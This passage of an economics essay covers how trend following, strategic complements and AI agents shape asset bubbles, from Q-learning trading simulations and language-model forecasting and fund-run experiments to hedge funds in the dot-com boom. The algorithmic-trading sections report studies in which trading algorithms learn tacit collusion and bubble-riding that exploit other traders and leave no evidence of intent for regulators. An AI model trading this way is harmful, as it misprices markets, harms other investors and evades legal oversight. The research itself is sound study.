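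Arnold and Brunner also conclude from this that the extra 1 can be regarded as fair payment for the risk of trading against the trend followers, and the price of 2 as efficient. This depends partly on what "efficient" means. An asset that sells for 2 and pays 1 on average is overpriced relative to its payments, even if nobody can profit from the gap without risk. Arnold and Brunner also find that overreaction still occurs when a second piece of news arrives later, although the price may at first rise too little, or even fall, after good news.

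An ordinary share has no payoff day, but Arnold and Brunner suggest the term can loosely mean a time when a company's profits and dividends change markedly. On that reading, the 1990 mechanism is most plausible shortly before such a change, in an asset that is hard to value and popular with people who remember its recent gains.

### How a trading algorithm learns

The speculators in the 1990 model work out in advance what trend followers will do. An algorithm can arrive at similar behaviour by trial and error. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives a plain account of the usual method, called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face and a column for each trade it could make. Each entry estimates how much profit that trade will bring in that situation, including profit in later periods. After every trade the algorithm blends the result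 into the old entry:

new entry = (1 − w) × old entry + w × result

The result is the immediate profit plus a discounted value for the best trade available in the situation that follows. The weight w sets how fast new experience displaces old. If an entry is 50, the result is 30 and w is 0.1, the new entry is 48. The algorithm usually picks the trade with the highest entry. It sometimes tries another at random, but less often as the entries stabilize.

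The algorithm learns the table's entries rather than having a strategy programmed in, so the entries depend on what the other traders did while it was learning. If those traders are also algorithms, they were learning too, and Goldstein argues that researchers therefore have to study such algorithms together.

### Algorithms that correct too little

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators know what the asset is worth. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker who sets the price, and a large group of investors who ignore information about value. The speculators are Q-learning algorithms that remember only the previous period's value and price and can't communicate.

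Speculators who know what a share is worth reduce each other's profits when they compete to buy it. Suppose a share is worth 60 and trades at 50. If five of them buy heavily, they may push the price to 59 and earn 1 per share. If they all buy less, the price might stop at 55, and they would earn 5 per share on fewer shares. A cartel would choose to buy less, which would leave the share mispriced by 5 instead of 1 and make its price a worse guide to what the company is worth.

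The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Goldstein reports that this happened when noise traders moved the price only a little or a lot, but not in between; the two cases have different causes.

With little noise, the algorithms learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each speculator holds back as long as the price stays near the level that restraint would produce. If the price strays too far, they all trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profit. Noise has to be low for this threat to work, because an unusual price must be good evidence that somebody has cheated. The speculators' own trades also must not move the price too much, so the market needs plenty of investors who ignore information. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators could sustain this arrangement under those conditions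 but not otherwise.

When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms held back because they had wrongly learned that aggressive trades earn less than cautious ones. Suppose aggressive trades earn 10 on average, with large swings, and cautious ones earn a steady 8. If an aggressive trade loses 20 and w is 0.1, the algorithm's entry for aggressive trades drops from 10 to 7. The algorithm now prefers cautious trades, so it collects no new results that would correct the entry. A lucky aggressive trade raises the entry only temporarily, because the algorithm keeps trading aggressively and the entry drifts back to 10, until the next unlucky one. When all the speculators have become cautious in this way, the price stays further from value and each of them profits from the others' mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger case "artificial intelligence".

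With w at 0.01, the unlucky trade in the example would lower the entry only to 9.7, and the algorithm would keep trading aggressively. Accordingly, the simulated profits from this bias were higher when the algorithms forgot faster. A more capable learner should therefore correct prices better in a noisy market, but not in a quiet one, where holding back is profitable and not a mistake.

Dou and colleagues doubt that firms would upgrade their algorithms. They argue that if one firm did, its rivals would have to follow and all of them would end up with almost no profit, so speculators settle on similarly basic algorithms. That would take a lot of restraint, because the first firm to upgrade takes money from its rivals until they catch up, and trading firms have seldom passed up an advantage just because it might not last.

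### Algorithms that learn to make a bubble

Speculators who hold back leave an error in place without enlarging it. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes a second study, with Goldstein and Ji, in which speculators do enlarge the error. The market contains trend followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against a mispricing. The speculators can profit by buying together until the trend followers join in, and then selling to them. They can also do the reverse, by selling first.

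Unlike the many small speculators in the 1990 model, these few can keep the profit they make by buying early, provided they cooperate. One obstacle to cooperation is what economists call time inconsistency, when a plan that was attractive at the start is no longer attractive when it has to be carried out. Suppose three funds plan to push a share worth 60 up to 90 and then sell over the following week. Once the price is at 90, each would rather sell everything on the first morning. Funds that foresee this have little reason to start buying.

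The other difficulty is weak punishment. A cartel normally deters cheating by threatening fierce competition afterwards, which would cost the cheat its future profits. But if one fund sells early and the bubble never grows large, there is little profit for the others to take away.

In the simulations, the algorithms overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein describes these as similar to the triggers in the collusion study but more elaborate, because they have to sustain coordination across a whole sequence of trades rather than a single level of restraint. When the asset's value rose, the algorithms pushed the price above that value, then wound down their positions at the trend followers' expense as the price fell back.

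The simpler algorithms in the collusion study, which Goldstein calls reactive because they respond only to past outcomes, did not produce this pattern. The new ones have a planning module, which anticipates how a trade now will change later trading conditions. Buying a share at 70 that is worth 60 looks like a mistake unless the algorithm connects it with the followers who will pay 90. A reactive Q-learner could in principle make the connection, since each entry in its table includes the value of what comes next. But it would have to hit on the whole sequence by chance repeatedly, while its rivals were doing the same.

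The speculators are informed about value in both designs. In the second, they are also skilled at foreseeing how the market will respond, and this added capability makes the mispricing larger.

According to Dou, however, the algorithms converge on this behaviour only when trend following is strong. This may be because there is little profit in exploiting weak trend followers. In the 1990 formula, with α at 1, the price overshoots by only 11 per cent when β is 0.1, compared with 100 per cent when β is 0.5.

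### A crowd of small learners

Learning algorithms can also amplify a trend without coordinating, as the small speculators of 1990 do. Aldridge (2026) shows this in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* for cryptocurrency exchanges where a formula sets the price instead of a human dealer. Under this formula, every purchase from the exchange's pool raises the price and every sale lowers it.

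In this model a herd of trend followers buys after each rise and sells after each fall. Each of the other traders can ride, by trading in the direction of the last move and closing the position one round later, or lean against the herd by doing the reverse, or stay out. A rider earns on average

λhq − κ

where h is the size of the herd, λ is the effect of a trade on the price, q is the chance that the price keeps moving the same way, and κ is the fee. A trader who leans earns −λhq − κ, which is always a loss. Riders also make trends more persistent, so q rises with their number and riding becomes more profitable the more others do it. Riding is a strategic complement.

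Either almost everyone ends up riding or almost no one does. Aldridge sets h at 0.3, λ at 1 and the fee at 0.2. Before the fee, a rider would earn 0.185 if nobody else rode (q = 0.62) and 0.216 if everybody did (q = 0.72), so riding is profitable only when enough others ride. The tipping point is at about 21 per cent. In simulations, the share of learners who rode fell to under 1 per cent when it started at 15 per cent, and rose to 98 per cent when it started at 40. Runs of falling prices lasted an average of 3.6 rounds in a market full of riders, compared with 2.6 when the herd traded alone.

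Betting against the trend never makes money in this model because the model leaves out fundamental value. Only chance turns a trend around, so a trader has no reason to expect a reversal. The result therefore doesn't refute Friedman. Aldridge accepts that correction could come from traders who compare the pool's price with a price elsewhere. It could also come from market makers, who earn a spread for taking the other side of the herd's trades. With market makers and no riders, the average run of falls shortens to 2.0 rounds. But in one example, the market makers all leave when the riders' capital passes 0.51 and return only after it drops below 0.21.

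### From simulated markets to real ones

Researchers who experiment on people worry that their subjects will behave differently outside the laboratory. Goldstein thinks this is unlikely to be a problem with AI agents, since "they do not know the difference between the two", and considers the results quite credible as a guide to real markets. Dou and colleagues more modestly call the collusion study qualitative and a proof of concept.

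Goldstein is right that the algorithm, given the same table and the same situation, will make the same trade on a real exchange. But the table came from one particular market, and another market would have produced a different table. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, for example, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices, and the one rewarded for risk-adjusted profit performed most steadily. Each agent trained separately, and its trades couldn't move the price. In the later paper on learning agents and market makers, Aldridge argues that the same profit-seeking agent would learn to ride the trend if it were put into a pool with a herd and enough others were already riding. A regulator who tested the agent alone would have classed it as stabilising.

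The number of speculators is one of the features most likely to differ between the simulations and real markets. In the theory behind the collusion study, collusion gets harder as the number of informed speculators grows, and a large share market has many of them. The studies by Dou, Goldstein and Ji therefore apply best to small or specialised markets where a few firms know much more than everyone else. The simulated speculators in the collusion study also all ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but isn't essential, and that real firms' algorithms may be nearly as alike if they build on the same underlying models.

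The simulated trend followers keep following a fixed rule even though it loses them money, and their funds are restored each round. Real trend followers can run out of money, lose interest or notice what is happening. If they do so faster than the algorithms learn, the algorithms never find a stable pattern to exploit. But new trend followers keep entering real markets, so the algorithms may still have some to exploit even as individuals drop out.

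Learning also takes a long time. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussion of the collusion study, Yang (2025) points out that the study examines what the algorithms do once learning has settled down. Aldridge's simulated learners went through 400 rounds of adjustment, each based on 20,000 trading periods, for a total of 8 million periods. That would take about 900 years at one period an hour, or three months at one a second. A trading firm could wait three months, but the market would have to stay much the same throughout while the algorithm lost money on its experiments. A firm would more likely train the algorithm in its own simulator, and what the algorithm learned would then depend on how well the simulator imitated the other traders. Traders built on language models, such as those in *Machine Spirits* (2026), start out with general knowledge,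 so we can infer little about them from these training times.

Field evidence is almost entirely missing. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, and that large hedge funds are adopting AI. But a tool for placing orders is very different from a speculator that creates bubbles, and Goldstein acknowledges that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. An investigator would also find no plan or messages between the algorithms, which would make it hard to apply laws that require proof of intent.

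Prices offer some evidence about trend following. Aldridge proves that a market full of trend followers and a market full of traders who lean against them can have exactly the same volatility and turnover, even though runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first and 1.2 in the second. Testing whether rises tend to follow rises can distinguish the two markets, while the usual measures of risk can't. That test found no significant net feedback in hourly data for three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. By Aldridge's formula, about 11,000 observations are enough to detect feedback one-twentieth the size of ordinary news with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, and two years of hourly prices supply roughly 17,000. But the formula assumes that the size of news doesn't vary over time, and in these markets it plainly does. Net feedback would also be zero both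 if nobody followed trends and if many traders did but market makers absorbed their trades.

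## When a few naive agents move everyone else

Speculators who buy ahead of trend followers and players who buy a worthless asset in the bubble game add to a mistake because they expect others to make it too. That expectation is a reason to join in when actions are strategic complements, but a reason to do the opposite when they are strategic substitutes. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) compared the two cases for a population in which only some agents form good expectations. They found that these sophisticated agents offset the naive ones under substitutes and imitate them under complements. Their later paper, *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), found that naive agents have a disproportionate effect on an economy when its members' actions are complements.

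### The crowd's error in one line

Call the right action 0, and suppose that a share s of the crowd always chooses 1. Everyone else knows this and does best to choose b times the crowd's average action. The slope b is positive under complements and negative under substitutes. The average action, A, then satisfies

A = s + (1 − s)bA, which gives A = s/(1 − b(1 − s))

If 20 per cent of the crowd is naive and b is 0.9, the capable agents choose 0.64 and the crowd's average error is 0.71, or 71 per cent of the naive agents' error. If b is −0.9, the capable agents choose −0.10, slightly on the other side of the truth, and the average error is only 12 per cent of the naive agents' error.

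| Naive share of the crowd | Average error at b = 0.9 | At b = 0 | At b = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If everyone starts out naive, 34 per cent of the crowd must become capable to halve the error at b = −0.9, and 91 per cent at b = 0.9. Removing nine-tenths of the error requires 83 per cent and 99 per cent respectively. Under strong complements (b = 0.9), a gradual spread of skill therefore reduces the error only slightly until very few naive agents are left.

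The error also depends on what the capable agents are good at. Suppose they know the truth but don't know that some agents are naive. They choose 0, because 0 is best if everyone chooses it, and the average error equals the naive share, 0.20. If they can also predict what other agents will choose, the average error more than triples to 0.71 when b is 0.9, but falls to 0.12 when b is −0.9.

The crowd's average error can exceed the naive agents' own only if b is above 1. If a fifth of the crowd is naive, the average error is 1.67 times the naive agents' own when b is 1.1, and it grows without limit as b approaches 1.25. Something outside the formula, such as a shortage of money, then has to stop it.

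### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues compared the two cases in the laboratory in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Their working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes the design. In Amsterdam, 78 people, mostly students, formed 13 groups of six. In each of 50 periods they forecast the next price, knowing past prices and their own past forecasts but not anyone else's. A perfect forecast earned half a euro.

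In seven groups the price followed the forecasts, as in a speculative market where traders who expect a higher price buy more:

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a little noise

In the other six it moved against them, as in a crop market where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so bring the price down:

price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a little noise

The two kinds of market have the same fundamental price, 60, and differ only in the sign of b. The best forecast is the price itself, so b is 0.95 when the price follows the forecasts and −0.95 when it moves against them. If one member of a group of six always forecasts 70 and the other five respond perfectly, the formula puts the price at 67.7 in the first kind of market and 59.1 in the second.

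Real participants had to learn, and the sign of the feedback also affects learning. If all six forecast 70 in a market with positive feedback, the price is about 69.5. They miss by half a unit and earn more than 99 per cent of the maximum, so they have hardly any reason to suspect that 70 is wrong. In a market with negative feedback, the same forecasts produce a price of about 50.5, and they all earn nothing.

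In markets with negative feedback, where the price moved against the forecasts, the price settled close to 60, usually well before the tenth period. In markets with positive feedback, where the price followed the forecasts, group members agreed with each other almost at once, often after a single period, but on the wrong price. The price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two of the seven groups it seemed to hover above. A single odd forecast never destabilised the markets with negative feedback, but in some with positive feedback it shifted both the price and the other members' forecasts and made the swings larger.

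Nearly everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. The experimenters paid people for predicting the price, and even when a group's price is far from 60, a person can predict it very well by anticipating the others' forecasts. Paying for accuracy therefore did little to correct the error in these markets.

These results support the formula only in part, because Heemeijer and colleagues did not plant naive members among sophisticated ones, and in the positive-feedback markets nearly everyone followed the trend, rather than a sophisticated majority reluctantly copying a few trend followers. On average, people in those markets expected about two-thirds of the last price change to happen again, whereas people in the negative-feedback markets ignored trends. Since the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, the market must have produced this difference in apparent rationality.

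### Prices after a change in the money supply

If a country halves its money supply and every seller halves their prices, nobody is better or worse off. In practice, sellers adjust slowly. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, created such changes in the laboratory and told participants about them in advance. They found two reasons for the delay, money illusion (judging a sum by its face value instead of by what it will buy) and anchoring (staying close to a familiar number).

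These habits mattered more when sellers' prices were complements. Adjustment was then very slow and had relatively large real effects, whereas prices that were substitutes reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly. The formula shows how a few slow sellers could cause this. Say the old price was 100, the new equilibrium price is 50, and one seller in five stays at 100. The average price is then 86 if b is 0.9 and 56 if b is −0.9.

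Fehr and Tyran also found that participants' expectations were considerably more rational when actions were substitutes than when they were complements. The formula holds the naive share fixed, but in their experiment that share seems to rise under complements, which adds to the collective error. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), by the same economists, notes that many people break the rules of rational choice, yet models that assume full rationality often predict the aggregate correctly. The experimental result helps explain this puzzle, because such models should be correct mainly where actions are substitutes.

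*The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) disputes the size of the effect. Participants in such experiments look up their earnings in printed tables, and some entries stand out more than others. Changing which entries stood out reduced the gap in initial adjustment between substitutes and complements by 59 per cent. The rest of the gap seems to exist because participants have fewer sensible-looking strategies under substitutes. This is a serious objection to Fehr and Tyran's numbers, but it doesn't apply directly to the forecasting experiment, where participants only had to name a price.

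Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr brought this work together in *Science* in 2006. According to *Camerer and Fehr*, a set of reading notes on the article at adambrown.info, they write that under complements a small change in starting conditions can have a very large effect on the outcome. In the table above, for example, when b = 0.9 the average error is 9 per cent if 1 per cent of agents are naive, and 53 per cent if 10 per cent are.

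### Language models in the same markets

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the Amsterdam experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that have long since been superseded. Each market had six copies of one model, with nearly the same instructions as the human participants.

| Forecasters | Price moves against the forecasts | Price follows the forecasts |
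|---|---|---|
| People | Settles within about 10 periods | Swings widely in some groups, settles in others |
| GPT-3.5 | Settles after about 25 periods | Large, slow swings; never settles |
| GPT-4 | Settles after 10 to 15 periods | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |

Like people, both models followed trends when the price followed the forecasts and mostly ignored trends otherwise. GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did, and GPT-4 about as strongly. GPT-4, the better model, therefore made the smaller error even under complements, where the price follows the forecasts. All the models saw the full price history, but GPT-4 failed to settle in either kind of market if it could reread its reasoning from only one earlier period instead of three or more.

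In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price could have kept rising for as long as the models expected it to, because the price equation has no built-in turning point. In period 39, one of the six models forecast a price 2.5 lower than its previous forecast, and the price stopped rising. The model's written reasoning still predicted a further rise. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the high randomness setting they used. Over the next few periods, the other five models gradually followed the price down. Because b was close to 1, one random slip was enough to reverse the price even though every participant still expected a rise.

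Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show how strong models behave among weak ones. Testing that would require markets that mix the two.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists often use a guessing game to measure how far ahead people think. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should say 33. One who expects the others to say 33 should say 22, and the next step gives 15. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all reach 0, the only equilibrium.

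In this game b is two-thirds. If a fifth of the players guess 50 and the rest respond perfectly, the average is 21 and the best guess is 14. In the original experiment people averaged about 37, so the best guess was between 24 and 25. A player who guesses 0, as the theory prescribes, usually loses.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the game to six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Once Teo set aside the 3-billion model, larger models guessed lower from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which suggests more steps of reasoning. But only four models remained in that range, and they would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. The 3-billion model's average guess was 0.9 or 44.5, depending only on how heavily Teo had compressed it. The largest model guessed 44.4 every time, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it may have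 taken two correct steps from the wrong starting point.

Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which stronger, frontier models went further, guessing around 18. Against a human crowd that averages 37, that is about six too low, while the average human guess is about twelve too high. Better reasoning brings these models closer to the winning number, although they overestimate people's foresight.

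Teo also measured something close to b. In a public goods game, four players each hold 20 tokens, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Teo told the models what the others contributed on average and asked what they would contribute. For each one-token rise in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. People who match others' contributions usually add 0.5 to 0.7.

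A steeper response makes a group easier to lead astray. With a fifth of the group fixed on a mistake, the group would keep 24 per cent of it at a slope of 0.2 and 38 per cent at 0.6. But this slope shows how willing a model is to reciprocate, which also helps a group to cooperate. It isn't a best response, because a player who wants only money contributes nothing, whatever the others do. The formula also assumes that players adjust their play, which the models hardly did. Over ten rounds, people cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions at every size stayed level or rose slightly on average.

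### Deciding whether to leave a fund

Withdrawals from an investment fund are complements when the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay those who leave. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, had AI investors play this game. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave now and receive 1 each. To pay out 1, it must sell assets worth 1.25. If W of the others leave, an investor who stays gets

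2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Below 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do. Above 0.77, staying is. In between, the right choice depends on how many others leave. At θ = 0.52, seven investors who leave for no good reason make leaving the best choice for the other 23. At θ = 0.70, it takes 27.

Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning algorithms trained over half a million rounds. The algorithms ended up acting together, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. That is how each should act if the others decided by coin toss. The best outcome for the group would have been to stay whenever θ was above 0.5, so the algorithms' threshold was only slightly too high.

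The other investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Their arithmetic was accurate. At θ = 0.55, for example, staying and leaving pay the same if 13.3 others leave, and the average figure in the models' reasoning was 13.6. But between the two bounds some left and some stayed, even though they all had the same prompt and the randomness setting was zero. The ones that stayed expected the others to see that staying was best for everyone. The ones that left assumed that the others would choose at random, or prepared for the worst. When either choice is right as long as enough others make it, an investor can't work out by calculation alone which one the others will make.

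The ranking reversed when Anand and colleagues made θ the chance that the fund would pay double rather than nothing, which kept the average return the same. The language models behaved as before, but the algorithms now left at any θ up to about 0.85, although above 0.77 an investor does better on average by staying, even if all the others leave. They did so because an algorithm stops trying an option after a few bad results, which also made Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms too cautious in noisy markets. When investors who stayed got 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the algorithms' cut-off fell by about 20 percentage points.

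The language models coordinated better when each investor saw θ with a small private error. Each model reasoned that the others would leave if their readings fell below some cut-off, calculated that cut-off, and acted much as theory predicts. Fewer models left when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning funds or investors. Anand and colleagues suspect that training has made such models cautious about money. As with the printed tables in the pricing experiments, the way a problem is presented can change what agents expect of each other, and when actions are complements, that can change the outcome.

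### When the slope changes

Many real settings combine both kinds of feedback. In a housing market, people who expect higher prices buy sooner, which pushes prices up, while builders who expect higher prices build more, which pushes prices down. If buyers alone would give b = 0.9 and builders subtract 0.45, the share of the error that remains in a crowd that is one-fifth naive falls from 71 per cent to 31 per cent. But buyers can act within weeks and builders need years, so b may stay near 0.9 for most of a boom and fall only when the new houses are finished.

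The slope can also depend on how large the error already is. When a share worth 60 trades at 65, a skilled trader may buy because trend followers will probably push the price to 80. At 150, the same trader may decide that few buyers are left and sell. If most skilled traders think this way, b is positive for small errors and negative for large ones, so these traders enlarge a mispricing up to some point and then shrink it. Shleifer and Vishny's fund managers are a reason to expect the opposite. They lose money and clients as a mispricing grows, so the traders who trade against an error may be weakest when it is largest. The forecasting experiments can't settle this, because they use the same slope at every price.

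Feedback can also weaken without changing anyone's choice. In another version of the fund game, all the investors can leave, and the money runs out once four-fifths of them have gone. After that, another withdrawal doesn't hurt those who stay, since they get nothing anyway, but it lowers each leaver's chance of being paid. The advantage of leaving shrinks from 1 to 0.8 as the last fifth withdraw, but leaving remains better than staying. The Q-learning algorithms left even more readily in this version, at any θ up to about 0.95.

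## What professional investors did in past bubbles

If skilled traders ride bubbles, they should own overpriced shares while prices rise and make money by selling before others do. Trading records can test both predictions, but they rarely show why somebody bought, because a manager who knows a share is overpriced places the same order as one who thinks the price is justified. Most of the disagreement over the field evidence is therefore about whether professionals knew the shares were overpriced.

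### Hedge funds in the technology boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel studied how hedge funds traded the most expensive shares on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange popular with technology companies. They ranked the shares by each company's market value relative to its sales, since many of the companies had no profits. The most expensive fifth quadrupled in value in about two years up to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

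American institutions that manage more than $100 million must report their shareholdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel collected these reports for 53 hedge fund managers for 1998 to 2000, taking the names from lists published before 1998 so that later success couldn't influence the choice. In March 2000, the technology shares in the study made up 31 per cent of the managers' share portfolios and 21 per cent of the whole market.

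The managers had already cut their technology holdings in early 1999. Stanley Druckenmiller, then chief investment officer at George Soros's firm, later said they had been too early in "calling the bursting of the internet bubble". They went back in during the third quarter of 1999, and technology rose from 16 to 29 per cent of their portfolios. The shares almost doubled over the next five months.

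The quarterly reports leave out short positions, so a fund could have owned some technology shares and bet against others. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this with the funds' monthly returns. If the managers had been short of technology overall, their funds would have done worse whenever technology beat the market. Instead, funds run by the five largest managers earned about 0.17 percentage points more for each point by which technology outperformed, which implies that technology made up 49 per cent of their net shareholdings. That figure is probably too high, because the same method gives 37 per cent for the reported holdings, whose true average was 21 per cent, but the funds clearly owned more technology shares than they had sold short. The managers did sell short, mainly to protect against a fall in the whole market.

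Even funds that specialised in short selling showed no particular interest in technology until July 1999. They had built up a large and very well-timed bet against it by March 2000, but they held only about 0.3 per cent of hedge fund assets.

The managers did not leave the sector quickly at the peak, but they were better at leaving individual companies. Technology shares peaked at different times, and hedge funds on average owned 0.54 per cent of a company one quarter before its peak and 0.40 per cent at the end of the peak quarter. They moved the money into technology shares that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings at the end of each quarter would have beaten shares with a similar size, price-to-sales ratio and recent return by 4.5 per cent over the following quarter. Because the comparison shares had similar recent returns, buying shares that had already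 risen doesn't explain the gap.

Luck might explain the managers' success with technology shares. The study covers only twelve quarters, and chance alone would produce an advantage this large a little less than one time in ten. But Brunnermeier and Nagel point out that the same managers had no comparable success with other shares, which they take as evidence against both luck and the idea that the managers hadn't noticed the bubble. They conclude that the managers understood that technology shares were overpriced and could partly predict the enthusiasm of less skilled investors.

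The first half of that conclusion is harder to establish than the second. A manager who sincerely believed in the internet, and was good at telling which internet companies were about to fall out of favor, would have had the same record. Druckenmiller's remark is better evidence than any of the returns that managers knew the shares were overpriced, but it comes from one firm. The numbers do show that hedge funds as a group did not correct the error. They also count against explanations that rely only on the difficulty or danger of short selling, since these managers owned the shares.

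### Tiger and Soros

Two of the largest managers responded to the boom in opposite ways. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares and had sold almost all its technology holdings by the end of 1999. The returns of its Jaguar fund suggest that it was also betting against the sector. Soros's firm held about as little technology as Tiger at the end of 1998, but in the third quarter of 1999 it raised technology stocks from under 20 per cent of its portfolio to about 60 per cent.

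Clients took money out of Jaguar and put it into Soros's Quantum Fund. In October 1999, Tiger doubled the notice clients had to give before withdrawing money, from three months to six. Clients still withdrew about a quarter of Jaguar's assets in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that the fund would close.

Betting against the bubble put Tiger out of business, a kind of failure that Shleifer and Vishny had described three years earlier and that Tiger illustrates well. Soros's firm rode the bubble and lost some of its gains and some of its clients, because Quantum still held a lot of technology stock when prices turned. This is a comparison of only two firms.

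### Who bought before March 2000 and who bought afterwards

The 53 managers owned only about 0.3 per cent of all American shares, too little to inflate a bubble by themselves. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by Griffin, Harris and colleagues, covers a wider group that includes individual investors and all large institutions, among them 688 hedge fund firms.

A fund's technology holdings can grow because the shares go up, because savers send it more money, or because its manager decides to buy. Griffin and colleagues wanted to isolate the manager's decision. Suppose a fund starts a quarter with $100 million of technology shares, the shares gain 20 per cent, and the fund puts $10 million of new savings into the sector. If it ends the quarter with $150 million of technology shares, the manager decided to buy the other $20 million.

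| Buyers of technology shares | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by their own decision | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |

Technology shares rose more than fivefold in the first period and lost 73 per cent in the second. Institutions made only 31 per cent of the purchases of other shares before the peak, so they favoured technology in particular. Individuals did most of the buying in the smallest technology companies, but those made up little of the sector's value.

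Griffin and colleagues used daily Nasdaq clearing data to see who was buying and selling as the market turned, sorting more than 500 brokers by the kind of client they served. The general institutional group stopped adding to its holdings on 7 March 2000, two days before the technology index peaked. Over the following weeks, institutions sold shares equal to 0.87 per cent of the sector's value, while most groups of individual investors bought, especially customers of discount brokers. The index fell by 31.6 per cent between 27 March and 28 April.

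This looks like the coordinated exit in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, and Griffin and colleagues read it that way. Still, 0.87 per cent is a small amount of selling for so large a fall, and the timing can't prove that the selling caused the fall. Institutions also didn't all act alike. Independent investment advisers, who had put more money into the sector than hedge funds had, bought heavily during the six months after the peak, so if they were riding the bubble, they failed to get out in time.

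### Did the buyers know?

A less flattering explanation is that many professionals were trend followers. An earlier study, *Investor Behavior over the Rise and Fall of Nasdaq* (Griffin, Harris and Topaloglu, 2003), found that institutions bought from individuals on the day after the market rose and sold after it dipped, both before and after the peak. An investor who followed this rule without considering value would have bought throughout the rise and sold during the fall. In De Long and colleagues' model of trend following, skilled speculators exploit such traders.

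Experience seems to have made a difference. Greenwood and Nagel, in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, used mutual fund managers' ages as a rough measure of experience. Around the bubble's peak, younger managers held more technology stock than older managers with the same investment style. Unlike the older managers, they also chased trends in technology stocks. Inexperience could therefore explain much of what looks like mutual funds deliberately riding the bubble. It is less likely to explain the hedge funds' behavior, given how well they timed their sales of individual stocks.

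The professionals might also have made a reasonable estimate that turned out wrong. Nobody in 1999 knew what the internet would be worth. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite a calculation that prices at the peak made sense only if several hundred companies grew, on average, faster than some of the fastest-growing firms in history, and if investors also accepted no return for decades. That is a strong case against prices across the sector, but a manager could still have thought a particular company was the exception.

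That defence doesn't work in six cases that the economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler identified in 2003. Griffin and colleagues looked at who traded in them. In each case, a parent company had sold part of a subsidiary to the public and planned to give the remaining shares to its own shareholders. If each parent share entitles its owner to two subsidiary shares, and these trade at 40, the parent share should cost at least 80, unless the rest of the parent's business is worth less than nothing. In the six cases it cost less, so a buyer could get the subsidiary's shares more cheaply through the parent, however bright the subsidiary's future.

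Institutions bought shares in the subsidiaries despite the overpricing. Between 60 and 12 days before the overpricing ended, they bought shares worth 1.5 per cent of the subsidiaries' market value. Then they began selling. Specialists in options and other derivatives sold throughout the last 30 days, while discount brokers' customers were still buying at the end.

Six companies are a small sample, and the records group institutions together, so those that ignored the subtraction when they bought may not be the ones that sold in time. But uncertainty about value can't explain these purchases. Either the buyers overlooked simple arithmetic that the financial press could do, or they expected to resell at a higher price.

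Faster reactions to company news don't explain the wider pattern either, because institutions bought rising shares and sold falling ones even on days without news about the company. Among the largest companies, the shares that institutions had bought most heavily relative to individuals in the year before the peak fell the most in the two years after it. Most of that difference disappears after adjusting for how expensive the shares were to begin with, which suggests that institutions went wrong mainly by preferring the most expensive shares.

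### A London bank in 1720

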